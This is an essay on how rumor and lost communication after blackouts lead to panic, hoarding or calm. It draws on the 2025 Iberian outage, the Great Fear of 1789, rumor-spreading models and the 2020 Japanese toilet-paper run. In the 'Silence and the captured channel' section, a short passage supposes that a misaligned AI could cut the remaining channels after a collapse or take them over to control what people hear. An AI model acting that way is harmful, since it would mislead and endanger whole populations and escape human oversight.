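# Rumor and communication breakdown as triggers of conflict after infrastructure failure

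## What fails, what keeps working, and how people usually behave

When electricity fails across a whole region, most of the ways people learn what happened fail too, some immediately and others over the next several hours. People must then decide whether to stock up, leave or defend themselves based on claims they cannot check. Rumor and lost communication have sometimes led to hoarding, mass flight and violence after such failures, but more often they have not. The outcome depends partly on which channels keep working and who speaks on them.

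A rumor is an unverified claim, true or false, that people pass on because it bears on what they should do. "The water goes off tonight" is a rumor when a neighbor repeats it without knowing whether it is true. Disinformation is a false claim that someone spreads knowing it to be false. The same sentence can be disinformation when the person who invented it spreads it and a rumor when others forward it in good faith. Psychologists have modeled how rumors spread since the 1940s, but this section starts with the physical communication channels, because the ones that still work determine who can hear what.

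### The order in which channels fail

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was measured in unusual detail. The grid collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 Spanish time. Atalayar's *A historic power outage paralyses Spain and Portugal for almost 11 hours* cites Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez as saying that 15 gigawatts, 60% of national demand, was lost in five seconds. According to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, most of the peninsula had no power for about ten hours, and some areas for longer.

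Home connections failed first, because Wi-Fi routers stop as soon as they lose mains power, as do televisions. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025), an analysis for the network-measurement company Ookla, describes how households in Portugal then moved onto the mobile networks at once, just as operators were switching off 5G and lowering transmission power to save their batteries. Landlines no longer offer much of a fallback, because newer ones run over home broadband, whereas the old copper lines drew current from the telephone exchange. Copper now accounts for only about a quarter of household landlines in Britain, according to *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a report by the UK communications regulator, Ofcom. Ofcom's guidance asks landline providers to keep emergency calls possible for at least one hour, but some providers do this with a handset that needs a mobile signal.

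Mobile service therefore depends heavily on the batteries at the masts. Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, tracked the Spanish networks through the day using background signal scans from phones. Before the cut, fewer than 0.5% of users had no service. Within half an hour that share had climbed well above normal, probably because small city cells with little or no backup had dropped out. After two hours it was about 12% on the worst-hit operator. Losses then slowed, before a second, sharper round four to eight hours after the cut, as the batteries at the big masts ran down. At the worst point, between 21:00 and 22:00, more than half of users in many regions had no signal, and in parts of Andalusia this was still the case at 06:00 the next morning. Kehoe infers from the steps in this curve, not from site inspections, that operators had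 fitted batteries in tiers of roughly two, four and six hours.

In Portugal, whether people lost mobile service depended more on their operator than on their region, so by early evening one neighbor in Lisbon could have had service while another did not. At worst, just over 16% of MEO customers had no service, compared with nearly 30% on NOS and almost 70% on Vodafone. DIGI, a newer operator with a network concentrated in cities, lost service for more than 90% of its customers within four hours and stayed down for over a day. Kehoe thinks this points to a failure of its central equipment as well as its masts.

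Britain has better figures on backup times, which come from the operators themselves. In October 2024, Ofcom asked all four UK mobile networks what backup power each mast had. About 20% of sites could run for at least an hour without mains power, and 5% for at least six hours. A phone making an emergency call can use any network in range, so around two thirds of the population could still reach the emergency services in a national outage of up to about an hour. Ordinary calls and data can't switch networks in this way. The two-thirds figure also comes from a model that assumes the surviving masts don't become congested as everyone moves onto them, which the Portuguese experience makes doubtful. The government's Emergency Alerts go out from the same masts, so it would lose this warning system at about the same time as the public lost mobile service.

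Norway requires telecoms networks to have at least two hours of backup power, or four in rural areas. *The Government submits to public hearing the royal decree* (Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2025) sets out a Spanish draft that would require the most important facilities to run on backup power for 24 hours and mobile networks to keep 85% of the population covered for four. The decree was still a proposal in late August 2026, according to *Telecoms operators must prepare for stricter power resilience requirements; towercos can help* (Langham, 2026). Four hours of battery power would have kept Spanish mobile networks running until 4:30 p.m. in the blackout, which lasted until late evening for most people.

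### What still works

A surviving channel, meaning any means of communication that still works after the failure, may still lack confirmed news to broadcast. In Iberia the main surviving channel was radio. In an interview with The Fix, *Spain-Portugal blackouts*, Nuno Domingues, news director of the Portuguese station TSF, said the station was off the air for a few seconds before backup power took over. It then broadcast live for hours about dead cash machines, closed shops and fuel stations, and halted trains. People gathered in the street around old transistor radios. But without mobile lines, TSF could keep in touch with only a few of its journalists, and it had only a few pieces of official information to read out.

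Many people may not hear the radio early in a blackout. For *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025), Spain's state polling institute, the Centre for Sociological Research (CIS), telephoned 1,752 adults in mainland Spain on 29 and 30 April. Half of them (49.6%) already had a battery radio at home, and another 3.3% bought or borrowed one on the day of the blackout. A larger share, 62.1%, listened to the radio that day, presumably with the help of neighbors and of car radios, which need no mains power. But about 58% of these listeners took more than an hour to hear a broadcast, and 35.8% took more than two, so only about a quarter of adults heard any radio within an hour of the cut.

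Satellite links kept working for the few who had them. Xataka On's *While Spain and Portugal Went Dark, Starlink Kept Users Online* reports that Starlink provided a stable connection all day to users who could power their own router and antenna. However, Madory (2025), in *Lunes Sin Luz*, an analysis of the day's internet outages, lists effects on Starlink service in Spain. The core of the internet also kept running, but most people lost their connection to it. A peer-reviewed study that the Internet Society describes in *When the Lights Went Out* found that traffic to core infrastructure fell by up to 70% but did not stop.

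Amateur radio operators are licensed hobbyists who can run a transmitter off a car battery and reach others far away. They are few, and what they hear gets to everybody else by word of mouth, which needs no power but leaves no record of who spoke first.

### Panic and looting in disaster research

Since the 1950s, sociologists have looked for panic among people left in the dark without news, and have mostly not found it. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), E. L. Quarantelli defined panic narrowly as acute fear and loss of self-control, followed by flight without regard for others. People panic in this sense only when they think that they may be trapped, that they are powerless, and that nobody will help them. Frightened people in disasters mostly look for their families, ask others what is going on, and help whoever is nearest.

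Looting is also less common than its reputation suggests. Quarantelli and his colleague Russell Dynes found it rare and furtive in natural disasters, whereas crowds looted openly in the urban riots of the 1960s. *Metaphors Matter* (2006), by Kathleen Tierney and two colleagues, argues that the belief in widespread lawlessness itself did harm in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, because press accounts, many of them exaggerated, helped persuade officials to put policing the flooded city ahead of rescuing people.

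Most of the evidence for calm behavior after disasters comes from floods, tornadoes, earthquakes and explosions, in which the acute phase was short and undamaged towns nearby could send help. Quarantelli recognized this limit. In essays written after Katrina, he distinguished disasters from catastrophes, in which the damage reaches most of a community at once, local officials cannot do their jobs, and neighboring places have problems of their own. He had also studied one case of large-scale looting, on the Caribbean island of St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Widespread looting can also happen in a short outage, as it did in New York in July 1977 during a blackout of about a day, but calm is still more likely in a blackout of that length. There is very little evidence either way about how people would behave if a grid stayed down for weeks across several countries.

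### What people did and believed on 28 April 2025

The Iberian case fits the usual finding well. Trains stopped with some 35,000 passengers on board, and Atalayar reports that ordinary citizens directed traffic in Barcelona. In the CIS survey, 78% said they had felt no fear at any point, and 88.2% rated the behavior of their neighbors and the people they came across as good or very good. Only 3.8% rated it bad or very bad. CIS's summary, *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025), reports that fear was more common among women (29.1%) than men (13.5%), and most common among people aged 25 to 34 (31.6%). González del Pozo (2025) reanalyzed the same interviews and found that people who felt they had enough information tended to report less fear. This may be because information calms people, or only because calm people are more easily satisfied with the information they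 have. The interviewers also called after the worst was over, when relief may have made people more generous about their neighbors.

People were calm but not well informed. When asked what caused the blackout, 46.2% named an accident or a fault in the electrical system, 26.6% chose a deliberate act, and 15.9% did not know. The question gave a cyberattack as an example of a deliberate act, which may have led a few people to choose that answer. Grid officials had publicly ruled out a cyberattack by 29 April, the first day of interviews, but nobody had yet established the cause. An expert panel's final report, published in March 2026 and covered in PV Tech's *Spain approves electricity system reinforcement measures after blackout report*, attributed the collapse to "many interacting factors". By that finding, about a quarter of Spanish adults were wrong about the cause of the largest blackout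 in their country's history. Most people (59.6%) also thought the government had told them too little, and their most common complaint was the lack of information about causes.

Researchers at the MediaLab of Iscte, a university in Lisbon, traced the claim of a Russian cyberattack to about 11:50 Portuguese time, some 20 minutes into the blackout. According to Essential Business' *First posts blaming Russia for April 28 blackout came from Portugal*, it started with posts reproducing a supposed CNN International story that quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. The Commission later denied it. Whoever composed the story presumably knew it was false, but most of those who forwarded it on WhatsApp presumably did not, so disinformation had turned into rumor within minutes. Essential Business does not explain how the researchers chose their posts, and they could have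 missed an earlier source on a private channel. Twenty minutes into the blackout, most phones still worked and most people had not yet reached a radio, so the rumor began to spread before the signal was lost and before most people heard the news.

For its *Rapid Response Report* (2025), CAAD, a group that campaigns against climate disinformation, ran keyword searches in Spanish, Portuguese and English through a monitoring tool that drew mainly on X. It also searched by hand on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, which rank popular items first. This sample is useful for tracing the order in which stories appeared, but it is a poor guide to how many people believed them. In the first hours, much of the most popular material was accurate, cautious or a joke. The first big speculative story in all three languages was that a cyberattack had caused the power cut. A Portuguese minister, Manuel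 Castro Almeida, lent it credibility when he told a journalist who asked that it was possible. The story shrank after officials ruled out an attack, although power was also coming back by then. Claims that renewable energy had caused the collapse gained ground 12 to 24 hours after the cut. CAAD was likely to find such claims because it exists to look for them.

*Analyzing Spanish-Language YouTube Discourse During the 2025 Iberian Peninsula Blackout* (2025) reports the most alarming figure but has the weakest sample, 76,398 comments under 360 videos from the day of the outage. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled 46.1% of the comments as containing misinformation. A manual check of 100 of these confirmed 86, but the study reports no check of the comments the model labeled as free of misinformation. The comments were collected on 16 May, so many came from people whose power had been back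 for days, and the sample was not limited to people who had lived through the blackout. The paper also says that about 90% of the two grids were still offline early on 29 April, which is inconsistent with an outage of about ten hours in most places. The 46.1% is a share of YouTube comments, so it should not be compared with the CIS figure of 26.6% as though both measured public belief.

The comments are more useful for showing whom people blamed. Among those that gave a cause, 43.9% pointed to the government or politicians and 7% to an outside attack. The most common call to action was for accountability or protest. Moscow and Madrid are far from most people's neighborhoods, which may be part of why so much false belief and anger led to so little conflict. A rumor that the family next door had cut the cable or was hoarding bottled water would have given people someone nearby to blame. The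 other likely reason is that the power came back before most households ran short of anything important, so the quarter who suspected an attack never had to act on the suspicion.

### Silence and the captured channel

Silence means that the usual channels are down and no confirmed information arrives. Parts of Spain and Portugal came close to this for some hours, but anyone who found a radio could still get information, and the broadcasters were trying to help. A captured channel still works, but someone whose aims are hostile to the audience chooses the content.

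A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system could exploit an infrastructure collapse by shutting down the remaining communication channels, or by keeping them running and controlling what people hear on them.

It is unclear whether a silent channel or a captured one would be worse. Silence leaves people with only rumor and what they can see for themselves. A captured channel can give a whole city the same false instruction at once, but this works only while people believe it.

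## How rumors form and spread without confirmed information

When people have no confirmed information, they keep trying to explain what has happened, using what they can see and what their neighbors have heard. Psychologists began collecting the resulting rumors after a 1934 earthquake in India. Later theories of why rumors arise differ on whether they leave people better or worse informed.

### Why rumors arise

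An earthquake struck Bihar, in northern India, on 15 January 1934 and broke railways and telegraph lines across the province. Jamuna Prasad, a psychologist in Patna, recorded the rumors that spread in the following weeks and published them in *The Psychology of Rumour* (1935). Many predicted something worse, such as a flood already on its way from the Nepalese border, or another severe earthquake on the day of the lunar eclipse. Prasad argued that rumors arise when an event is unfamiliar, stirs a whole group, and has aspects nobody in the group can verify.

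Leon Festinger used this material in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), pointing out that the rumors came from places where people had felt the shock but seen little damage. He thought these people were afraid but could see no reason to be, so they accepted stories that justified their fear. After landslides in Darjeeling, where people could see the damage, another Indian psychologist, Sinha, found few rumors of worse to come. The two disasters differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but a blackout seems more like Bihar than Darjeeling, since everyone feels the effect and almost nobody can see the cause.

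Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied wartime rumor in the United States, put the conditions into a rule. The amount of rumor in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence:

R ∼ i × a

Allport and Postman's rule multiplies a subject's importance by its ambiguity, so there is no rumor if either is zero. A family with its own well does not care whether the water goes off tonight, and a family with the waterworks engineer at home already knows. Their best-known experiments tested how a story changes as people pass it on, rather than the rule itself. One person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. After five or six tellings, about 70% of the details were gone, and the rest had shifted toward what the tellers expected. Unlike people talking in a stairwell, though,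 the listeners could not ask questions.

Later tests support the ambiguity half of the rule better than the importance half. In 1955, Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick had the head of a girls' school take pupils out of class without explanation, and planted a rumor with some of their classmates. Girls who had seen a pupil removed passed the rumor on more, and made up more stories of their own, than girls who had only heard the rumor. On importance, *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) cites two studies from around 1980 in which the rumors that people thought least important spread most. People may be more careful with a claim that would do serious damage if it were wrong. Ralph Rosnow, who reviewed the experiments, considered anxiety the main factor instead.

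The evidence is also mixed on whether a rumor has to be believable to spread. Prasad and Sinha held that believability made no difference in natural disasters, while one of the later studies, of college students, found that believable rumors spread further. Both could be right. After a disaster, it makes sense for people to repeat a warning they half doubt, because ignoring a true warning does more harm than repeating a false one.

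The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who had collected rumors while interned with other Japanese Americans during the war, described rumor in *Improvised News* (1966) as collective problem-solving rather than a message that decays. When people want more news than the usual channels supply, they pool what they know until they have an account they can act on. One person brings a report, another interprets it, and a third doubts it. The group weighs claims with some care when the unmet demand for news is moderate, but people drop their usual standards when it is extreme, as they did in the killings after the 1923 Kanto earthquake in Japan. Shibutani's view explains how rumors can become more accurate over time, which one would not expect from Allport and Postman's experiments. It is also harder to test, because an observer can describe almost any conversation as problem-solving afterwards.

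### How many people a rumor reaches

None of these accounts gives the number of people who will hear a rumor. The mathematicians Daryl Daley and David Kendall worked out a way to calculate it in 1964. They divided a population into people who have not heard the rumor (a share x), people who are spreading it (y), and people who have heard it but stopped (z), so that x + y + z = 1. Everyone meets everyone else at random, and three things can happen:

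- A spreader meets someone who has not heard, and that person becomes a spreader.
- Two spreaders meet, find the story is old news, and both stop.
- A spreader meets someone who has stopped, and the spreader stops too.

If β is the rate at which each person meets others, the share who have not heard falls at the rate

dx/dt = −βxy

The spreaders gain these people and lose some of their own number whenever they meet somebody who already knows:

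dy/dt = βxy − βy(y + z)

Since y + z is the same as 1 − x, this becomes

dy/dt = βy(2x − 1)

Spreaders therefore increase until half the population has heard and decline after that. Dividing the second rate by the first removes both β and time:

dy/dx = −2 + 1/x

The rumor starts with almost nobody spreading it, so x = 1 and y = 0, and integrating from there gives

y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

At the peak, when x is one half, about 31% of people are spreading the story at once. The rumor is over when y returns to zero. Writing θ for the share who have still not heard by then gives

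θ = e^(−2(1−θ))

One solution is θ = 1, where the rumor never started. The other is θ ≈ 0.203, so about a fifth of the population never hears it, because spreaders stop spreading it when too many of the people they meet already know.

The share of people who never hear the rumor does not depend on the contact rate β. If slow travel made every meeting take ten times as long to happen, the rumor would take ten times as long to run its course but would still miss a fifth of the people.

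The result does depend on who meets whom. After a network failure, people mostly talk to those who live nearby. Spreaders soon run out of listeners on their own street, and the rumor can die there before reaching the next district, unless a driver or cyclist carries it across. More people therefore never hear it than the model predicts, because the model assumes random mixing. Changing the stopping rule can have the opposite effect. If people who find their news is old stop spreading it only half the time, which seems plausible on an evening with no television and little else to discuss, the exponent becomes −3(1 − θ) and the share who never hear falls to about 6%. So a collapse could produce districts where almost everyone has heard the story next to districts where nobody has.

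The model makes two other assumptions that fail when news takes days to travel. It assumes that no outside news arrives that could end the rumor, and that the rumor is a single story that doesn't change.

### The Great Fear of 1789

The Great Fear is the best-documented rumor to have spread on foot and horseback. Between 20 July and 6 August 1789, in the weeks after the fall of the Bastille, people across most of rural France came to believe that bands of brigands were about to attack them. In many places they also expected the brigands to cut down the unripe grain. No such army of brigands existed. *La Grande Peur et le complot aristocratique sous la Révolution française* (Tackett, 2004) recounts how Georges Lefebvre showed in 1932 that the Great Fear was a chain of panics from five or six starting points. This disproved the view, held by historians for more than a century, that somebody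 had organized the panic and that it had broken out everywhere at once.

In 2025 the physicist Stefano Zapperi and colleagues published an epidemiological study of the Great Fear in *Nature*. They took their data from Lefebvre, who had summarized the archival records with a date and place for each event, Zapperi told Popular Science (*Rumors spread like viruses. The French Revolution proved it*). The team mapped these events onto eighteenth-century roads and inferred the path the fear took from place to place. The earliest outbreaks on their map include Clisson on 20 July, Nogent-le-Bernard on the 21st and Vesoul on the 22nd, according to ZME Science's *The French Revolution spread like a virus and yet was remarkably rational*.

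One model of the Great Fear of 1789 is a variant of the standard disease model, in which people go from susceptible to infected to recovered. It tracks towns instead of people and adds a fourth state that allows a recovered town to catch the fear again. The epidemic peaked on 30 July and then fell quickly. Adrien's *How the Great Fear of 1789 spread like a virus!* gives its basic reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each early case causes, as 1.5. In the simplest disease model, that value would leave about 42% of towns untouched. Daley and Kendall's rumor equation is the same as that model's with a reproduction number of 2.

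Reports of how fast the Great Fear of 1789 spread differ by a factor of 24. The Japanese press release from Nature Asia (2025) gives 45 km an hour. The English release, Scimex's *Social science*, and Cerati's *The Great Fear of 1789 as an epidemic* both give 45 km a day, and Popular Science gives the equivalent, 28 miles a day. The hourly figure must be a mistake, because the fastest riders in the kingdom averaged only 10 to 15 km an hour. *The Road to Rebellion* (Albertus and Gay, 2025), a study of the royal horse post, describes a letter that went from Rennes to Nantes overnight in 1764, passing through eleven relays in about eleven hours. Relays stood 10 to 15 km apart.

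The rumor traveled 45 km a day, which was slow even for 1789. The Rennes letter covered more than twice that distance in one night, and Elster (2010), in *The Two Great Fears of 1789*, notes that news from Paris reached Lyon in two days, which is more than 200 km a day. The slower speed suggests that people carried the rumor by walking or riding to the next village, with stops while each place raised its own alarm. Popular Science instead emphasizes written communication, because about 40% of the places in the *Nature* study lay near a postal relay. Elster, following Lefebvre, describes how villages sent runners for help and rang the tocsin, an irregular, insistent bell that neighboring parishes could hear at once. In an earlier panic, in 1703, villagers had mistaken the men who came to help them for the enemy.

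The rumor also changed as it spread, which a disease model leaves out. People in the west feared the English, while those near the Pyrenees feared the Spanish. Tackett finds that the brigands in the rumor became soldiers from Savoy just as the panic passed through Les Abrets, on the Savoy border, and that people farther from the frontiers often "corrected" the soldiers back into bandits. The priest of Champniers recorded his neighbors' reports that the threat was English troops, pandours (irregular soldiers), escaped galley convicts, thieves or brigands.

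### Was the panic rational?

Zapperi's team compared the outbreaks with local records and found that they were more likely in towns with more people, higher literacy, higher incomes and higher wheat prices. Land law also mattered. Parent and Bastidon (2025), two of the study's co-authors, explain in *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur* that in much of the south and east a lord had to produce written title to his land. If peasants burned the papers there, he lost his rights and the dues that went with them. In the center and west the burden of proof fell on the peasant, so a written renunciation from the lord was more useful than burning his papers. Attacks on property were most common where burning the papers ended the lord's rights. Parent and Bastidon conclude that the peasants knew the law and acted on it. They present this as decisive evidence for Lefebvre, who saw a political awakening,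 and against Jon Elster, whom they criticize for describing illiterate peasants carried away by wild stories.

The two older accounts differ less than that. Elster, who draws mainly on Lefebvre in his 2010 paper, calls the peasants' motives partly instrumental. He reserves the word "irrational" for their belief, based on flimsy evidence, that nobles had hired brigands at short notice to cut the grain. People can respond sensibly to a false belief. Tackett describes a notary in Luzech who heard a false report that 40,000 brigands were approaching by two roads. Reasoning logically from the report, he decided that mere bandits could not manage this, concluded that two coordinated armies were invading, and warned his friends.

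Tackett's work raises a more serious difficulty because he separates the panics from the peasant revolts of the same weeks, which covered perhaps a tenth of the area. Panics were about unknown enemies from outside, while revolts were about known people nearby, such as the local lord. The two mostly occurred in different places. In the part of the Mâconnais that was in revolt, the fear roused only two villages, and both soon turned on the local nobility instead. The burning of title deeds was part of the revolts. If the *Nature* data mix the two kinds of event, the link with land law may show that rebels were calculating without explaining why other people believed in brigands. Descriptions of the study don't make clear whether the data mix them, since Scimex refers to places that the rumors reached and ZME Science refers to riots. Repeating the analysis with only the panics in which nobody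 attacked a lord's property would help to show whether the link holds for panics too.

The other correlations also have problems. Lefebvre's records are letters and written accounts, and large, literate towns on post roads produced more of these, so a panic in a remote hamlet was more likely to go unrecorded. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't prove that the literate residents were the ones who panicked. The 40% figure means little unless we know what share of all French towns lay near a relay. Albertus and Gay found more local rebellion after a new relay opened in the decades before the Revolution. They attribute it to soldiers, police and tax enforcement, with no evidence that better information was the cause, so nearness to a relay may partly measure grievance against the state. ZME Science reports no significant link with recent spikes in wheat prices, although Scimex lists higher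 wheat prices as a risk factor. Both can be true if the usual price level mattered and the recent rise did not, but then hunger that summer is a poor explanation for the panic.

The fear peaked on 30 July and died out on 6 August, two days after the National Assembly abolished feudal privileges. Parent and Bastidon also read this timing as a sign that the movement had reached its goal. But the peak came five days before the abolition, and news from Paris took four days to reach Marseille, so the far south could not have known by the 6th. The fear could also have declined because the rumor had no new places left to reach.

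Tackett's own explanation is that people feared the collapse of public order. News of the July rising in Paris arrived in confused fragments while royal officials hid or left their posts, and people expected brigands to follow. He offers this as a working hypothesis, but it fits what witnesses wrote at the time, and it is the explanation most relevant to a modern collapse.

The panic killed few people for its scale, fewer than 20 according to Popular Science. According to Scimex's summary, the militias turned on landowners when the brigands failed to appear. This did happen in the Viennois and the Vivarais, where peasants decided that the lords had invented the story and attacked their châteaux, but Tackett treats these cases as exceptions. In many places, villagers asked a local noble to command the defense, and the scare brought the classes closer together for a while.

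### When crowds correct errors

During the Great Fear of 1789, a French village could learn that no brigands were coming by waiting a day. People in the Ain did so and concluded that somebody had played a bad joke on them, but their runners had already alarmed the next parish. Each place corrected its own error, yet the panic crossed most of the country, because the correction always started later than the rumor and gave nobody a reason to run to the next parish.

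Doubters also had reason to keep quiet. Elster, again following Lefebvre, explains that a man who scoffed and refused to take up arms might look like an accomplice trying to lull the village into a false sense of safety. Their silence affects second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe or will do. If everyone with doubts hides them, each doubter thinks he is the only one, and a village can prepare for an attack that few of its people expect.

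Social media removes some of these obstacles, since a denial can travel as fast as the claim and takes little effort to post. Zubiaga and colleagues summarize three earlier studies of false rumors on Twitter, whose results vary widely. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, about as many tweets denied false rumors as supported them. Users also corrected false stories during the 2011 riots in England, though sometimes slowly. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, supporting tweets outnumbered denials by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1 for the three rumors examined.

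How a rumor spreads probably depends partly on whether anyone in the crowd can check it. In 2011, a rumor claimed that the London Eye was on fire, which anyone near the river could check. After the Boston bombing, no bystander could say who had planted the bombs. *Information spreading during emergencies and anomalous events* (Bagrow, 2017) found that one eyewitness tweet about an arrest, a few hours after the explosions, set off a bigger surge of attention than the bombing itself had among the same group of users. The arrest turned out to be unrelated to the attack. The witness had apparently seen the arrest, but readers connected it to the bombing.

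Zubiaga's team then ran a broader study in which journalists followed nine news events as they happened, including the 2014 Sydney siege and the 2015 Germanwings crash. The journalists identified 330 Twitter conversations about rumors and marked when each rumor was confirmed or debunked. Users readily denied a rumor once it had been debunked, but before that they tended to support it whether it was true or not, so the level of support did not help distinguish true rumors from false ones. True rumors were also resolved sooner than false ones, so a claim still unsettled after some hours deserves more suspicion. While rumors were still unverified, news organizations often posted confident, well-sourced statements that proved wrong.

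The sample probably makes crowds look worse than they are. For the biggest events, it included only posts with about 100 retweets or more, and a rumor that its first few readers rejected would not have spread that widely. On the other hand, every one of these crowds had a working internet connection and reporters covering the event.

Official denials have limits. In 1942, Allport and Postman asked students whether American losses at Pearl Harbor were worse than the government admitted, and 69% said yes. President Roosevelt then addressed the rumors. Five days after the first survey, 46% of a comparable group still said yes, although few speakers have had more credibility than Roosevelt. Credibility is the weight an audience gives a message because of who appears to send it. Even when people believe a correction, it does not always calm their behavior, since some denials of shortages have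 increased buying.

A network failure removes the conditions that let crowds correct themselves, but not all at once. People can still check local facts, for example by walking to the pumping station, but not distant ones such as the cause of the blackout. Phones may also work just long enough to deliver a rumor, as happened in Portugal with the story of a Russian cyberattack, and people who then lose their signal are left with the story and miss the denial. The denial then has to spread by word of mouth. In Daley and Kendall's model, even a denial that people repeated as eagerly as the rumor would miss about a fifth of the population.

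## How rumor turns into hoarding

A household that hears a rumor of shortage and believes the denial can still have good reason to buy. If enough of its neighbors are about to empty the shops, nothing will be left tomorrow whether or not the rumor was true. A run is a rush on a limited stock in which each person acts early because they expect others to.

### A run in numbers

Take a town of 10,000 households that each buy one unit of food a day. The shops hold 30,000 units and deliveries have stopped, so at the normal rate the stock lasts three days. Then a rumor goes round that no truck will come for at least a week, and some households try to buy seven units at once. If f is the share of households that do this, demand on the first day is

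10,000 × (7f + 1 − f) = 10,000 × (1 + 6f)

If one third of the town buys more than usual, demand reaches 30,000 and the shelves are empty by the evening of day one, even though the other two thirds buy only their usual amount.

Suppose the rumor was false and a truck arrives on the morning of day four. The town had enough food to last until then, so nobody would have missed a meal without the run. Instead, about 6,700 households find nothing to buy on days two and three and go short by a total of about 13,300 units. The early buyers still have about the same amount in their cupboards when the truck arrives.

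Now take a household with a relative at the depot, who has promised that the truck will come on day four. This household knows the rumor is false. Buying ahead costs it something in money, cupboard space and an extra trip. Call this cost c, and call the harm of two days without food L. If q is the household's estimate of the chance that the shelves will empty today, it should stock up when

q × L > c

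If two days without food would be ten times as bad as the bother of buying ahead, a household should buy once it thinks the chance of an empty shop is above 10%. It can reach that threshold even if the rumor is false, because it only has to expect others to rush to the shop. Some of those others may also be guessing what everyone else will do.

Two outcomes are therefore possible. If people expect one another to shop normally, waiting is the best choice and the stock lasts until the truck comes. But if they expect a rush, their best choice is to rush too, and the shops sell out partway through the first day. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described bank runs this way in 1983, showing that a sound bank can fail because its depositors expect one another to withdraw. Deposit insurance helps because insured depositors no longer need to worry about what the others do. A purchase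 limit is the closest equivalent for a shop. With a cap of three units per household, the 30,000 units cover the whole town and nobody loses by arriving late, if the shop can recognize people who come back for more.

A rumor starts a run by changing q, which it can do even if few people believe it. Passers-by can see a queue outside a shop but not how many of the people in it believe the rumor.

### Japan's toilet paper shortage

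In late February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim spread in Japan that toilet paper was about to run out. Shelves emptied, even though Japan makes nearly all of its own toilet paper and had no shortage. In *Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption*, Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2022) collected about 4.5 million tweets and retweets from 21 February to 10 March that mentioned toilet paper and similar goods, then sorted the 10,000 most retweeted tweets by hand. Only 582 accounts had retweeted tweets that made the false claim or urged people to hoard, while 356,944 accounts, about 600 times as many, had retweeted corrections. Japanese users seem to have corrected the error well, unlike Twitter users after the Boston Marathon bombing. A government survey also found that only 6.2% of people believed in the shortage.

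Both figures probably understate how far the claim spread. A later search could not find deleted tweets or those from private accounts, and the claim could also spread through conversation and television. People may be reluctant to admit in a government survey that they fell for a hoax. Still, the errors would have to be very large to turn 6.2% into a majority.

Sales over those 19 days averaged about double the level of a year earlier. To find out which messages went with the buying, Iizuka and colleagues estimated how many people saw each kind of tweet each day. They counted the followers of every account that had posted or retweeted it and multiplied by 24%, Twitter's own figure for the share of users active on a given day. This gave seven groups: people who had seen only corrections, only the false claim, only reports that shops had sold out, or one of the four possible mixtures. They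 measured sales with an index from 1,200 supermarkets,

S = (sales today ÷ sales 364 days earlier) − 1

so that zero means no change on the year before and each day is compared with the same weekday.

The seven groups rose and fell together, which makes it hard for an ordinary regression to tell their effects apart. The team therefore used principal component regression. This method first combines the seven series into new ones, called principal components, that do not correlate with each other. It then fits sales to the components that help to predict them (here P₁, P₂ and P₄), with weights a and a constant b:

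S = b + a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + a₃P₄

The final step uses the weights to calculate a score for each original group. People who had seen only corrections scored highest, at 0.70, followed by those who had seen corrections and sold-out reports, at 0.50. Those who had seen only the false claim scored 0.09. The equation accounted for 96% of the daily variation in sales, and the team concluded that the corrections had driven the buying.

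The regression shows that two things moved together, and Iizuka and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed which caused the other. They found the reverse, that rising purchases led people to post corrections, less convincing, but it seems quite plausible. Someone who finds a bare shelf, or sees one on the evening news, has a reason both to post that there is no shortage and to buy the next pack they see. Corrections and sales both peaked on 28 February, so daily figures cannot show which moved first. Nineteen days is also a short series for choosing among seven components, and a short series is easier to fit closely. The third-highest score, 0.46, belonged to people who had seen all three kinds of tweet, so the result doesn't fully rule out the false claim as a cause either. Hourly sales figures, or a comparison between regions where the corrections arrived at different times, would be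 a better test.

The team then simulated a rule under which only people who had already seen the false claim would pass on a correction. Predicted excess sales fell by about half. But the simulation uses the effects estimated in the regression, so it can't be more reliable than the assumption about cause.

Their explanation for the buying is more persuasive than the regression. They attribute it to pluralistic ignorance, in which most people reject a belief but think that others hold it. A shopper who reads "there is no shortage, don't fall for the rumor" learns that there is a rumor and that other people may be falling for it. In the town of 10,000 households, suppose that 6.2% believe the rumor and buy seven units each. If only the believers stock up and everyone else buys the usual one unit, first-day demand is 13,720 units and the stock runs out during day three, about when it would have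 anyway. If the doubters each buy three units, just enough to last until the truck comes, first-day demand rises to 32,480 and the shops are empty that evening.

### The "90-day blackout" of 2026

In autumn 2026 many Americans stocked up for a blackout that nobody had announced. The rumor grew out of FORTRESS America, a military program that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched on 30 September to keep bases running if civilian power, water or communications fail. The rumor's 90-day figure seems to have come later. IBTimes UK's *'It's an Intolerable Risk'* traces it to a Fox News report of 25 October, based on documents that set a target for major bases to operate for at least 90 days without outside support. On TikTok, that target became a warning that the grid would be off for 90 days.

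The 17 November date came from a planned test of the national Emergency Alert System, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had announced on 17 September, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The law requires such a test at least once every three years, and this one was to interrupt radio and television for about a minute. IBTimes UK's *November 17 Blackout Panic Goes Global* (2026) adds that a 2023 episode of *The Simpsons* had shown a diary page with that date during a blackout.

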